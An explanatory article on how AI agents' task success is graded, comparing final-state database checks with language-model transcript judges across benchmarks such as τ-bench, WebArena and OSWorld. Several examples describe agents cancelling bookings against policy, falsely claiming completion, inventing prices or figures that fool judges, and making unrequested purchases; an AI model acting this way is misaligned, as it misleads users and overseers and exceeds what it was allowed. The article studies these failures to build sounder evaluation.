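# Checking the Final State of the Environment or Judging the Transcript: How to Verify That an AI Agent Finished Its Task

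## Two ways to decide whether an agent succeeded

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. To carry out a request, such as rebooking a flight or fixing a bug, it calls tools and acts on the results until it treats the task as finished. Someone then has to check whether it is. One way is to inspect the result, such as the booking record or the code. The other is to read the transcript of what the agent did and said and judge whether it succeeded. A second language model often does this because people are slow and expensive. Researchers use both methods to score agents on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), and companies need similar checks for the agents they run for customers. The two methods can give opposite results for the same piece of work.

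*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes such a case from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow this cancellation, so the agent should refuse. Instead, it cancels the booking by calling a tool named `cancel_reservation`, and the conversation ends politely.

After the conversation, the benchmark's scoring program compares the airline's database with the correct version. The reservation should still be there but is not, so the run fails. The score does not depend on the agent's manners or its reasons.

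A language model that read the conversation passed the same run. The conversation contained a request, a successful tool call and a polite ending, and if the agent told the customer that the booking was gone, that was true. The agent's mistake was breaking a rule in a policy document that the judge had not been given, though giving the same model the document changed little.

### What each method reads

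The software an agent acts on is its environment. For the airline agent, this is the reservation database and the tools that read and change it; for other agents, it is a website, a desktop or a code repository. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, describes the environment formally. At step *t*, the environment is in a state *s*ₜ. The agent's action *a*ₜ moves the environment to a new state by a fixed rule, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ₊₁, such as the web page now shown in the browser. The final state is whatever the environment contains when the agent stops.

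The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, reasoning and actions during the run, and of the observations that came back. It does not contain the environment's states. If an agent changes a customer's address and never opens the record again, the trajectory contains the command and the tool's reply, which may be just "success", but not the address as the database now stores it.

A judge may not see the whole trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges for web agents, writes the judge's input as *p* = *R*ⱼ(*o*₁, *r*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₙ), where the *r*'s are the agent's stated reasons and *R*ⱼ is the procedure that prepares the material for judge *j*. The procedure may keep only a list of actions or have another model summarise the pages. Here, "transcript" means the output of this procedure, which is what the judge reads, although Anthropic's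 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word for the complete record. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a judge cannot find an error in a step that the procedure removed.

The agent's last message to the user is its final answer, in which it often claims that the task is done. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the database may not contain a reservation. When the agent reports completion and the environment shows otherwise, the run is a false success. A side effect is a change that the user did not ask for, such as the irrelevant extra purchases that Lù and colleagues give as an example. The forbidden cancellation is neither, because the agent did cancel the booking and the customer had asked it to. The agent failed because it should have declined the request.

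With these terms the graders are easy to tell apart:

- A state check is a program that inspects the final state and returns a verdict without reading what the agent said. It often works from a reference state, the final state that a correct run should leave, which someone writes down in advance for each task. Tests that run on the code an agent left in a repository are state checks too.
- Answer matching compares the agent's final answer with a stored text. It suits questions ("when did I last buy shampoo?"), where the answer is the whole product.
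- A transcript judge is a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether the task succeeded.

*𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company behind the τ-bench family, uses a state check for one new set of tasks. Success on those tasks depends on correct updates to the database "rather than on how polished or convincing the conversation sounds".

Much of the literature runs the first two kinds of grader together under the name "rule-based". Anthropic lists string matching and verification of the outcome side by side as "code-based graders". Zhou and colleagues use both and report a single success rate over all their tasks. For a request to name the customer with the most cancellations, their program compares the agent's reply with "Samantha Jones". For a request to post a question in a forum, it opens the newest post and looks for the required words. Some of their answer matching is not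 even a fixed rule: where many phrasings would do, GPT-4 decides whether the reply means the same as the stored answer. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later set of more laborious web tasks, keeps this arrangement with a newer model in that role. (Such a model sees the final answer only, so it is not a transcript judge.)

Grouping different kinds of checks as "rule-based" can hide large differences in accuracy. Lù and colleagues had experts label runs from five web benchmarks and compared the labels with each benchmark's official score. Across all five benchmarks, the experts agreed with 83.8% of the official graders' passes, but agreement ranged from 100% on WorkArena to 25% on AssistantBench. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), WorkArena's graders check records and fields in a business application, whereas AssistantBench compares an answer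 from the open web with a stored one. AssistantBench contributed only 33 tasks, so its 25% probably rests on a handful of passes, and it isn't safe to attribute the whole gap to answer matching. Still, calling "rule-based evaluation" accurate or inaccurate means little unless we know what the rules checked. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates the methods, with different checklists for string matching, state matching, software tests and language-model judges.

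### Test oracles and the oracle problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. To test a program, they run it and use a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether the program did the right thing. The term dates from William Howden's work in 1978, and the standard survey is *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015).

Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a sequence of test activities (what the tester did to the system and what they observed) and returns true or false. Observations can include the contents of a database as well as printed output, so the definition covers both state checks and transcript judges. The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict for some behaviour.

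An oracle can come from a formal specification or from an earlier version of the same program, whose output the new version should reproduce. Some faults, such as crashes, can be recognized without a specification because they are wrong in almost any program. Where none of this helps, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information and treat the effort of human checking as a research problem of its own.

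The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A benchmark avoids the worst of it because its designers invent the tasks and can write a reference state for each. A company running a live service has no reference state for a request a customer has just made, because nobody has worked out what the database should contain once the agent has dealt with it. Im points out that this is why deployed services turn to transcript judges.

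A service without an answer key can still check some outcomes automatically. If the agent says it has booked a flight, a program can look for the reservation and catch a false claim. The same kind of check would miss a forbidden cancellation, because the agent reports cancelling the booking and the database shows that it did. To catch that error, the program needs to know whether the cancellation was permitted, which is information the answer key would have supplied.

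Barr and colleagues also define two properties an oracle can lack, soundness and completeness. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right, and let *D* be the oracle one actually has. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct, *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so a sound grader never passes a failed run (a false positive). *D* is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so a complete grader never fails a successful run (a false negative). In general an oracle cannot be both, so it matters how often a given grader makes each kind of error.

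### Counting a grader's errors

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 40 succeed and 60 fail, and a grader returns these verdicts (the numbers are invented):

| | Grader passes the run | Grader fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Run failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Recall is the share of successful runs that the grader passes (36 of 40, or 90%). The false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that it fails (4 of 40, or 10%). The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that it passes (12 of 60, or 20%). Precision is the share of passed runs that were successful (36 of 48, or 75%). The benchmark would report a success rate of 48%, although the agent succeeded in 40% of its runs.

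Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the 12 undeserved passes, and people often confuse them. A precision of 75% means that 25% of the passes are wrong, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the grader passes, which is 20% in the table. These two figures need not be so close. If the same grader judged a weaker agent that succeeded in only 10 of 100 runs, it would pass 9 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures. Its false-positive rate would still be 20%, but its precision would fall to 9 in 27, or 33%, because there would be more failures to pass by mistake and fewer successes to pass correctly.

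For this reason a precision figure does not carry over from one agent or benchmark to another unless the success rates are similar. If a study reports precision *P* and recall *R*, and the true success rate is *π*, the false-positive rate follows as

FPR = *R* · *π* · (1 − *P*) / (*P* · (1 − *π*)).

With the figures from the table, this gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 / (0.75 × 0.6) = 0.2, as expected. The conversion is impossible without *π*.

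Which measure matters depends on how the judge is used. Lù and colleagues rank their judges by precision, the share of runs judged successful that actually succeeded. They do so partly because a judge can select an agent's successful runs for training a model, and failed runs selected by mistake harm that training. Someone measuring how good an agent is has to care about both kinds of error, since wrongly passed runs raise the reported score and wrongly failed runs lower it.

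Other published figures use different denominators. Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. The comparable figure in the table is 4 of the 52 runs that the grader failed, about 8%, whereas the false-negative rate is 4 of the 40 runs that succeeded. The 15.3% also includes broken tasks that no agent could have completed, and it doesn't measure undeserved passes because the audit covered only recorded failures. Plain agreement is another common measure. The grader in the table agrees with the truth in 84 of 100 runs, but a grader that failed every run would agree in 60.

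### When the reference is wrong

Filling in the table requires knowing which 40 runs succeeded. Barr and colleagues write that the ground truth "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". Studies instead use a reference standard, which may be a set of tests, a reference state or expert labels. Any of these can be wrong, and the study will then count the error against the grader. Suppose that 4 of the 12 undeserved passes were successful runs that the reference had wrongly marked as failures. The grader's precision is then 40 in 48, or 83%, and its false-positive rate is 8 in 56, or 14%, both better than the study reported.

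Software tests can pass faulty code and fail correct code, as Zhu and colleagues note. Code that goes wrong in an unusual case will pass if no test covers that case. Anthropic describes the opposite error, in which a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place. An agent that writes a good script and saves it elsewhere fails.

Reference states have also been wrong. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench as having known faults in grading or in the task itself. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives examples, including the reverse of the opening case: some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that rightly refused would fail. The best accuracy on the leaderboard is 58.8% with all 50 tasks and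 83.1% with the 26 that remain after the faulty ones are removed, though the removed tasks may also have been inherently harder. Sierra has since corrected wrong expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

Sometimes the reference final state is defensible but too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen. The benchmark scored the run as a failure. Whether the run actually failed depends on whether the agent was supposed to satisfy the airline or the customer, which can't be determined by comparing databases.

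Most studies of graders ultimately rely on expert labels, which seem the safest standard, but experts don't always agree. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one agent's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed in 89.3% of cases on whether the agent had succeeded. In the remaining runs, roughly one in ten, at least one expert was wrong or the task had no clear answer. Barr and colleagues accept that one can treat the human verdict as correct by definition, but this makes correctness subjective.

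A judge's measured accuracy also depends on what it is compared with. *AgentRewardBench* reports that earlier work by Pan and colleagues tested transcript judges against WebArena's rule-based scores and found 80.6% accuracy for the best one. But across the five benchmarks in *AgentRewardBench*, including WebArena, the official graders passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have been cases where it correctly passed a run that the rules had failed.

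## How benchmarks check databases, files, pages and code

After the agent stops, a state check fetches something from the environment, such as a database, a spreadsheet or a web page, and compares it with what the task's author specified beforehand. Benchmarks differ most in how much they fetch. A program that looks up one field in a database misses any stray changes elsewhere, which comparing the whole database would catch.

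### Databases

τ-bench, which Sierra launched in June 2024, simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. Each task comes with a starting database and a list of reference actions, the tool calls that would change the database correctly. The grader applies the reference actions to a fresh copy of the starting database and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. The two must match exactly. In τ²-bench, the airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, so the comparison also covers thousands of records that the agent had no reason to touch.

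For the forbidden cancellation, the reference actions change nothing, so an agent that did nothing would pass this comparison. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that a run in the airline and retail tasks must also pass a communication check, which covers the information the agent had to give the customer.

In the telecom tasks that Sierra added in τ²-bench, the customer's phone is part of the environment, and the simulated customer can operate it. In one kind of task, mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode. Sierra builds the task from a function that creates the fault (`set_airplane_mode(True)`), a function that repairs it (`toggle_airplane_mode()`) and a function that checks the final condition (`assert_service_status("connected")`). A program then creates the fault, applies the repair and confirms that the condition holds once the whole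 repair is in place, and not before. Fifteen groups of these functions yield 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

Only the final conditions decide whether a telecom run passes. Any repair that reconnects the phone passes, even if it also changes something no condition mentions. Automatically testing each task rules out reference solutions that fail their own checks, but it does not show that the conditions capture what the customer needed.

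Sierra released the current version, τ³-bench, on 18 March 2026. *tau3-bench*, a page from the benchmark-running tool Harbor, lists 375 tasks in four domains. A task in the new banking domain may require database updates such as opening a dispute, freezing a card or issuing a credit.

AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, gives an agent that writes programs access to simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. It has no single reference database for a task. *ProST* (2025) reports that the benchmark's 750 tasks take an average of 9.8 calls to the apps, and that the grader checks the final database against several handwritten assertions. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) adds that these tests cover unintended changes as well as completion. In a hypothetical task where a user wants to pay a friend back for dinner, one assertion would require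 a payment of the right amount to the right person, and another would fail the run if any other payment had appeared. The agent could find the friend's details in any app, as long as it left everything else unchanged.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to office work. Its ThinkingBox benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance, IT support at an online bank, and IT and personnel support at a consultancy. The agent has to follow a written policy (3,684 words in the booking domain), and a simulated user reveals some facts only when asked. Every task includes a check of the final database, and 30 also include one or more yes-or-no conditions on the agent's final reply.

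### One complete check, written out

A task described in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows all the parts of such a check. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The booking starts with an empty list of special requests, and a support ticket is open. The agent has to get the booking reference, add the request to the booking, close the ticket with the right resolution and tell the guest that the hotel may not be able to provide a quiet room. In the failure Microsoft describes, the agent says it has added the request, but the list is still empty.

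The pseudocode below follows Microsoft's test, with the comparison of databases spelled out field by field.

```
load a fresh copy of the hotel's records and save it as BEFORE
let the agent talk to the simulated guest until it stops
AFTER = the hotel's records now
REPLY = the agent's last message to the guest

# Required changes
booking = AFTER.bookings["BKG-44935348"]
ticket  = AFTER.tickets["TCK-74016400"]
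fail unless booking.special_requests contains the quiet-room request
            and nothing else
fail unless ticket.status is "solved"
fail unless ticket.resolution_action is "modification-completed"

# Forbidden changes
ALLOWED = the three fields named above
for every field of every record in BEFORE or AFTER:
    if the field is not in ALLOWED:
        fail unless its value is the same in BEFORE and AFTER

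# Reply owed to the guest
fail unless a language model answers "yes" to the question:
    does REPLY say that the hotel cannot guarantee the room?

pass
```

The loop runs over records in either copy, so the run fails if the agent deleted a booking or created a second one. Such a check can easily be too strict. If the hotel's software stamps each record with the time of its last change, every correct run will fail unless the author adds that field to the allowed list.

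Li and colleagues write the rule for combining conditions as a product. With *m* conditions, each returning 0 or 1, the verdict is *V* = *c*₁ · *c*₂ · … · *c*ₘ, so one zero fails the run. An agent that left the list of requests empty therefore fails, whatever the verdict of the language model at the end. Microsoft gives that model only the reply and uses it to check one narrow point, because an agent can phrase the warning in many acceptable ways.

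Microsoft replaces the first two parts of the pseudocode with a single line. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of all the data, for the final database and the reference database, and requires the two to be equal. Forbidden changes don't have to be listed, because any difference alters the hash. But harmless differences alter it too. If a tool lets the agent word the request itself, "away from lifts" and "away from elevators" give different hashes. The article also shows a looser version that looks up the booking and the ticket and tests only the three required values. This version wouldn't fail an agent over a different timestamp, but it would also pass one that had changed another guest's booking.

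### What twenty runs of each task show

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of the 507 tasks. They report pass@1, the share of all runs that passed, and pass^20, the share of tasks a model passed in all 20 runs. A third measure, pass@20, counts tasks passed at least once. The GPT-5.4 figures below come from Microsoft's article and the others from the paper.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
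|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 25.25% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would pass about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It actually did so on 47.53% of tasks, so its successes are concentrated in tasks that it passes every time. GPT-5.4 has almost the same pass@1, but its successes are spread more widely. It passed 128 tasks every time, failed 45 every time and had mixed results on the remaining 334.

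Random grading errors can greatly lower a measure like pass^20. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of correct runs at random, an agent that did a task correctly 20 times would get a perfect record only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A comparison of databases adds no random errors of this kind, because it gives the same verdict whenever the final state is the same. But if the reference state is wrong, the comparison fails every correct run of the task, and the result looks the same as 20 failures by the agent. Some of the 45 tasks that GPT-5.4 never passed could therefore, in principle, be faulty.

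The paper also sorts the failed runs by what went wrong. Averaged over 14 models, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet precondition from which the agent did not recover. In another 10.3%, a tool call succeeded but left the wrong data, for example by changing the wrong record, and sometimes the agent reported success. A database check should add the most to a reading of the transcript in these runs, because every call in them returned normally.

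### Files and applications

A desktop often has no single database to compare. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 tasks on a virtual machine running Ubuntu, with a separate checking script for each task. Each script specifies what to fetch and which function evaluates it. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies from Chrome, the script fetches the browser's cookie data from the virtual machine, and the function tests whether any of Amazon's cookies remain. For a spreadsheet task, the script fetches the file that the agent edited and a finished reference file, and the function compares them. The benchmark uses 134 different evaluation functions.

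Much of the work of writing these checks goes into reaching the data. Xie and colleagues installed their own extension in the VS Code editor so that a script could read the editor's internal settings, and they used a decryption tool to read account details from the Thunderbird mail program. Some scripts save a file or reopen an application before fetching data, because work that exists only on the screen would otherwise not count. To check an unsent draft email, the script reads the text from the compose window.

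Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, and the agent earns credit on each by declaring it infeasible with a special `FAIL` action. The grader looks for this action rather than checking the final state, because an agent that gave up for a bad reason would leave the same desktop as one that worked out that the task was impossible.

A check on a single file or setting can also miss changes elsewhere. The cookie test as described would pass an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, unless the test also checked the other cookies. Any of the hundreds of scripts could also contain a mistake. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, later spent about two months with a team of roughly ten people working through more than 300 pieces of feedback, and released the repaired benchmark as OSWorld-Verified.

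OSWorld's tasks took people about two minutes, while the 108 workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one workflow, the agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, recover employee details from an earlier report, and react to a message that arrives halfway through. The graders check the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task and award partial credit, because a single pass-or-fail grade would give zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed only the last step. In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

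Long lists of checkpoints also make full completion sensitive to small grading errors. If each of 27 checkpoints independently rejected 1% of correct work, about 24% of perfect runs would fall short of full marks. To audit for such errors, the benchmark's builders had people solve each task from start to finish and had several agents attempt it. They also looked for undeserved credit. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the script checks only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass.

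A program cannot check some outcomes in these workflows by comparing fields, such as whether an edited image meets a visual requirement. For these, *OSWorld 2.0* has a language model answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Before using a checklist, the builders tested it on states they had labelled correct and on incorrect states that were easily mistaken for correct ones. The model's judgments account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

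### Web pages

WebArena combines answer matching with checks on the browser's address and on page content. The address check suits requests to find a page. For example, when a user asks for the merge requests assigned to them (proposed code changes awaiting their review), the program compares the address of the agent's final page with a stored address that filters by the user's name.

For requests that change a site, Zhou and colleagues write a locator, a small program that finds the relevant content. It may query the site's database, call the site's programming interface or pick an element out of a web page. In the forum task from the previous section, the newest post must contain "a car in NYC" and its address must contain `/f/nyc`, the path of the New York forum. A longer post that contained that phrase and also said something absurd would pass. A run in which the agent also deleted an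 old post would pass too, because the locator retrieves only the newest one.

*WebArena Verified* is the current, repaired version. Its builders audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring searches with comparisons that account for data type. According to documentation from ServiceNow, the business-software company that publishes it, the old page checks broke when a site's layout changed. The new ones inspect network events, meaning the browser's requests to the site and the responses it received. A navigation task passes if the last page request went to the expected address from the expected previous page and the site returned status 200, the code for success.

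This change makes the check more robust but moves it away from the final state. A network log records what happened during the run, so a successful response to a request is strong evidence that the database changed, but not a direct check of the database. The documentation also lists things that network records cannot verify, including whether specific text appears on the page. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that works through the sites' programming interfaces. Such an agent can produce the right result without sending the browser request that the grader checks for, so the study kept WebArena's older answer and page checks and used them with the new version's revised task descriptions and corrected answer keys.

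WorkArena checks the records directly. Its tasks run on a hosted copy of ServiceNow's software and include filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue. An order leaves a record in the system, so a program can compare the record's fields with the request, regardless of how the page looked. This may help explain why Dong and colleagues detected no wrong verdicts among the 24 failed WorkArena runs they audited, though the sample is small. A section below covers errors in web and desktop checks in full.

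### Code

Software tests run the code that the agent left instead of comparing it with a stored copy. SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives an agent a real code repository and a report of a problem that the project's developers have since fixed. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. The grader then runs tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, which must now pass. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, which must still pass.

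Suppose users report that a calendar program rejects 29 February even in leap years. A test that enters this date in a leap year fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has finished. Older tests, which already pass, check that the program accepts ordinary dates and rejects 31 April. If the agent removes all date validation, the leap-year test will pass, but the 31 April test will fail, and the run will count as a failure.

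In their comparison of benchmarks, Li and colleagues say that AppWorld checks for side effects, τ-bench partly does, and SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld don't. That seems a little harsh on SWE-bench, because the tests that must keep passing catch damage to old features. But an agent could still pass after breaking an untested feature or leaving stray files in the repository.

Terminal-Bench applies the same approach to work on the command line, such as configuring a network or analysing data. Each task comes with a container (an isolated copy of a small computer system), a solution that people have verified and a set of tests. The agent types commands and reads the output until it stops, and the task counts as solved only if the tests pass on the container's final state. It therefore doesn't matter whether the agent edited a configuration by hand or generated it with a script. The verified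 solution helps the designers avoid impossible tasks.

### What a state check needs

According to Microsoft, a benchmark must at minimum control the starting point and every way the state can change. In practice, this means restoring the environment to the same state before each run. Otherwise, an agent asked to book a room might pass because an earlier run had already booked it, or fail because someone else had taken it. WebArena runs its websites in containers and resets them with scripts. OSWorld restores a snapshot of the virtual machine, and ThinkingBox starts new server processes from the same records for every attempt, even when several run at once.

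A benchmark task is unusable if its environment can't be rebuilt or lacks something the task needs. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because they needed a copy of Wikipedia that was no longer available for download. Dong and colleagues found an OSWorld task about the battery percentage that no agent could complete because the virtual machine had no battery information.

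The grader also needs access to the environment that does not depend on the agent. ThinkingBox has separate tools for loading the starting records and collecting the final ones, and the agent never has access to these tools. Without this separation, the agent could alter the evidence, or the grader would have to rely on what the agent chose to look up.

Finally, someone has to specify the expected result as either a complete reference state or a list of conditions. A reference state covers everything but accepts only one outcome, while conditions can accept many outcomes but cover only what their author thought of. Either can be wrong, as the 24 faulty airline tasks on Princeton HAL's list show.

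### Where a state check does not work

Live websites meet almost none of these requirements. Their content changes, they block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, and outside researchers cannot reset them or read their databases. Zhou and colleagues give the first two problems as reasons for hosting their own sites, and *OSWorld 2.0* likewise recreates 31 services, including email, banking and team chat. OSWorld uses a partial workaround for tasks that depend on current information, such as how many times a paper has been cited. Its script looks up the live value during grading and compares the agent's result with it. This keeps the answer up to date, but it works only if the live site is reachable and its layout still matches the script.

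When a task asks the agent a question, a correct run and a wrong one can leave identical databases. A state check can confirm that the agent changed nothing, but the benchmark has to grade the answer separately. WebArena Verified requires the agent to return a structured response stating what kind of operation it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found, and checks each part for an exact match.

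Outcomes with many acceptable forms, such as a tactful email, are the hardest to check. *OSWorld 2.0* uses tolerant comparisons or a model's judgement if the range of valid results is limited. If it isn't, the builders narrow the instruction or drop the task. Li and colleagues also removed tasks whose outcomes they could not verify. These choices make the scores more trustworthy, but they also make the tasks less representative of the work people give to agents. An agent's success rate on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence of how well it would do jobs that nobody could reduce to a list of conditions.

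### Why most checks ignore the route

None of the checks on final records, files or code described above requires a particular sequence of actions. Earlier benchmarks often stored one demonstration of each task and compared the agent's actions with it. Xie and colleagues object that this penalises correct solutions that differ from the demonstration.

In Microsoft's quiet-room task, a correct run can easily differ from the demonstration. The demonstration might consist of looking up the booking, then the guest's profile, then changing the booking and updating the ticket. An agent could read the ticket first, skip the profile because it does not need it, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error. These runs end with the same correct records, but a test of the tool sequence would fail them all. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the order of tool calls. The case against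 checking the sequence is stronger for longer tasks, because each independent step multiplies the number of possible routes.

But sometimes the task also requires the agent to follow certain steps. A policy may require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before an irreversible change. If the agent doesn't ask and the customer would have said yes, the final database is the same as after a correct run, so a check that reads only the database passes both. Checking only the final state can also miss temporary changes. If an agent shares a private file with the wrong person and then withdraws access, the final permissions can be correct even though that person has already read the file.

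Benchmarks deal with this by adding conditions about particular events. ToolSandbox, another benchmark with a simulated user, checks intermediate milestones and forbidden events as well as the final outcome. τ²-bench lets a task's author require that certain tool calls appear in the trajectory, or that the conversation satisfies a statement such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", although its telecom tasks use neither. Microsoft accepts tests on tool calls when a task requires or prohibits a specific action. A rule about one event, such as "no change before confirmation", still lets the agent choose the rest of its route. But the grader must read part of the trajectory, and if the event is something said in conversation, a program may not be able to recognise it reliably.

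## How language models judge transcripts, and how often people agree

Benchmarks on live websites can rarely check the final state, and they often can't compare the agent's answer with a stored one either. For *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected 643 tasks on 15 real websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights, and tried to write down a correct answer for each. Only 22.3% of the tasks had a stable answer that they could list in full. The rest were open-ended, such as writing a summary, had too many acceptable answers to list, or depended on changing information such as flight prices.

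Stored demonstrations also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark that keeps a demonstration of each task, and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated demonstration. Both groups therefore had a language model read a transcript of the run and decide whether the agent had succeeded.

### What the judge gets to read

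WebVoyager's judge, originally GPT-4V, receives the task, the agent's final answer and screenshots from the run, but no list of actions. He et al. tested the judge with different numbers of screenshots on 300 runs that people had also judged. It agreed with people on 75.3% of runs when given only the last screenshot, 81.3% with the last three and 85.3% with all of them. Showing every screenshot was practical because the agents could take at most 15 steps. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still uses this protocol to keep its scores comparable with older ones, but with GPT-4o as the judge, reading the last 15 screenshots.

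Under its instructions, the judge should go by the screenshot if the final answer contradicts it, but should believe anything in the answer that no screenshot shows. The second rule protects an agent that read something off-screen, such as a downloaded PDF, but it also lets an agent invent a hotel price and pass if no screenshot shows the real price. When Xue and colleagues retested the judge, they found that invented content in final answers often led it to pass failed runs.

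WebJudge, which was built for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, is not given the agent's final answer. It first lists the key points stated in the task, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, it uses the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions to decide whether the agent completed the task. The instructions for this last step are strict. For example, if the user wants products under $50 and the agent filters for products under $25, the run fails, even though every product on the page is within the user's limit.

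Leaving out the final answer keeps invented claims away from the judge and lets it grade agents that don't return an answer. But the judge then cannot detect when an agent found the right page and gave the user a wrong answer or none.

Microsoft's Universal Verifier reads the agent's actions and final answer, and checks the answer against the screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares this verifier with both older judges.

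| | WebVoyager's judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The task itself | Key points from the task | A scored list for each task |
| Screenshots | All, or the last ones in a long run | The most relevant to the task | The most relevant to each criterion |
| Actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model in the comparison | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 |

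### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

The verifier first writes criteria for the task without seeing the agent's run. In early versions, one call to the model both wrote the criteria and scored them, and the model tended to write criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. It also added requirements the user hadn't asked for, such as ticket information and links in a task about finding a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The agent scored 5 out of 9 on that task and failed, but with the improved criteria it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

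Next, the verifier rates every screenshot against every criterion, which gives (*T* + 1) × *N* ratings for a run with *T* steps and *N* criteria. It then picks the few highest-rated screenshots for each criterion. One task was to buy the best men's face wash, according to *GQ* or *Men's Health*, on Amazon. The early screenshots were relevant to identifying the product and the last ones to buying it, so a judge that read only the end of the run would have missed the evidence about whether the agent had identified the right product.

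The verifier then scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's actions and words and then with the selected screenshots. Where the two disagree, it relies on the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that looked up an image-captioning model and reported a 6.2% improvement on a standard measure, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier also marks down claims that nothing in the run supports, which closes the gap in WebVoyager's instructions. It does accept some conclusions from missing evidence. For example, if no page shows a way to book online, the agent may reasonably report that there isn't one.

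A separate pass looks for side effects, since a list written beforehand can't anticipate every unwanted action. For example, a user asked an agent to compare delivery options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. After this pass, the verifier gives its verdicts and a diagnosis of what went wrong. The procedure takes a lot of compute. Checking a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, though many of them can run at the same time.

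### Separate verdicts on process and outcome

The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task given what the environment allowed. If *e*ᵢ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion *i* and *m*ᵢ is the maximum, then

process score = Σ *e*ᵢ / Σ *m*ᵢ,

where both sums cover only the criteria that apply. In one task, an agent had to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or report that there were no such flights. It earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed and 1 of 4 for the seat price, giving 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the last criterion would have dropped out of both sums and the score would have been 9/9.

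The outcome verdict is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that users forgive small things, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not invented facts or unrequested purchases.

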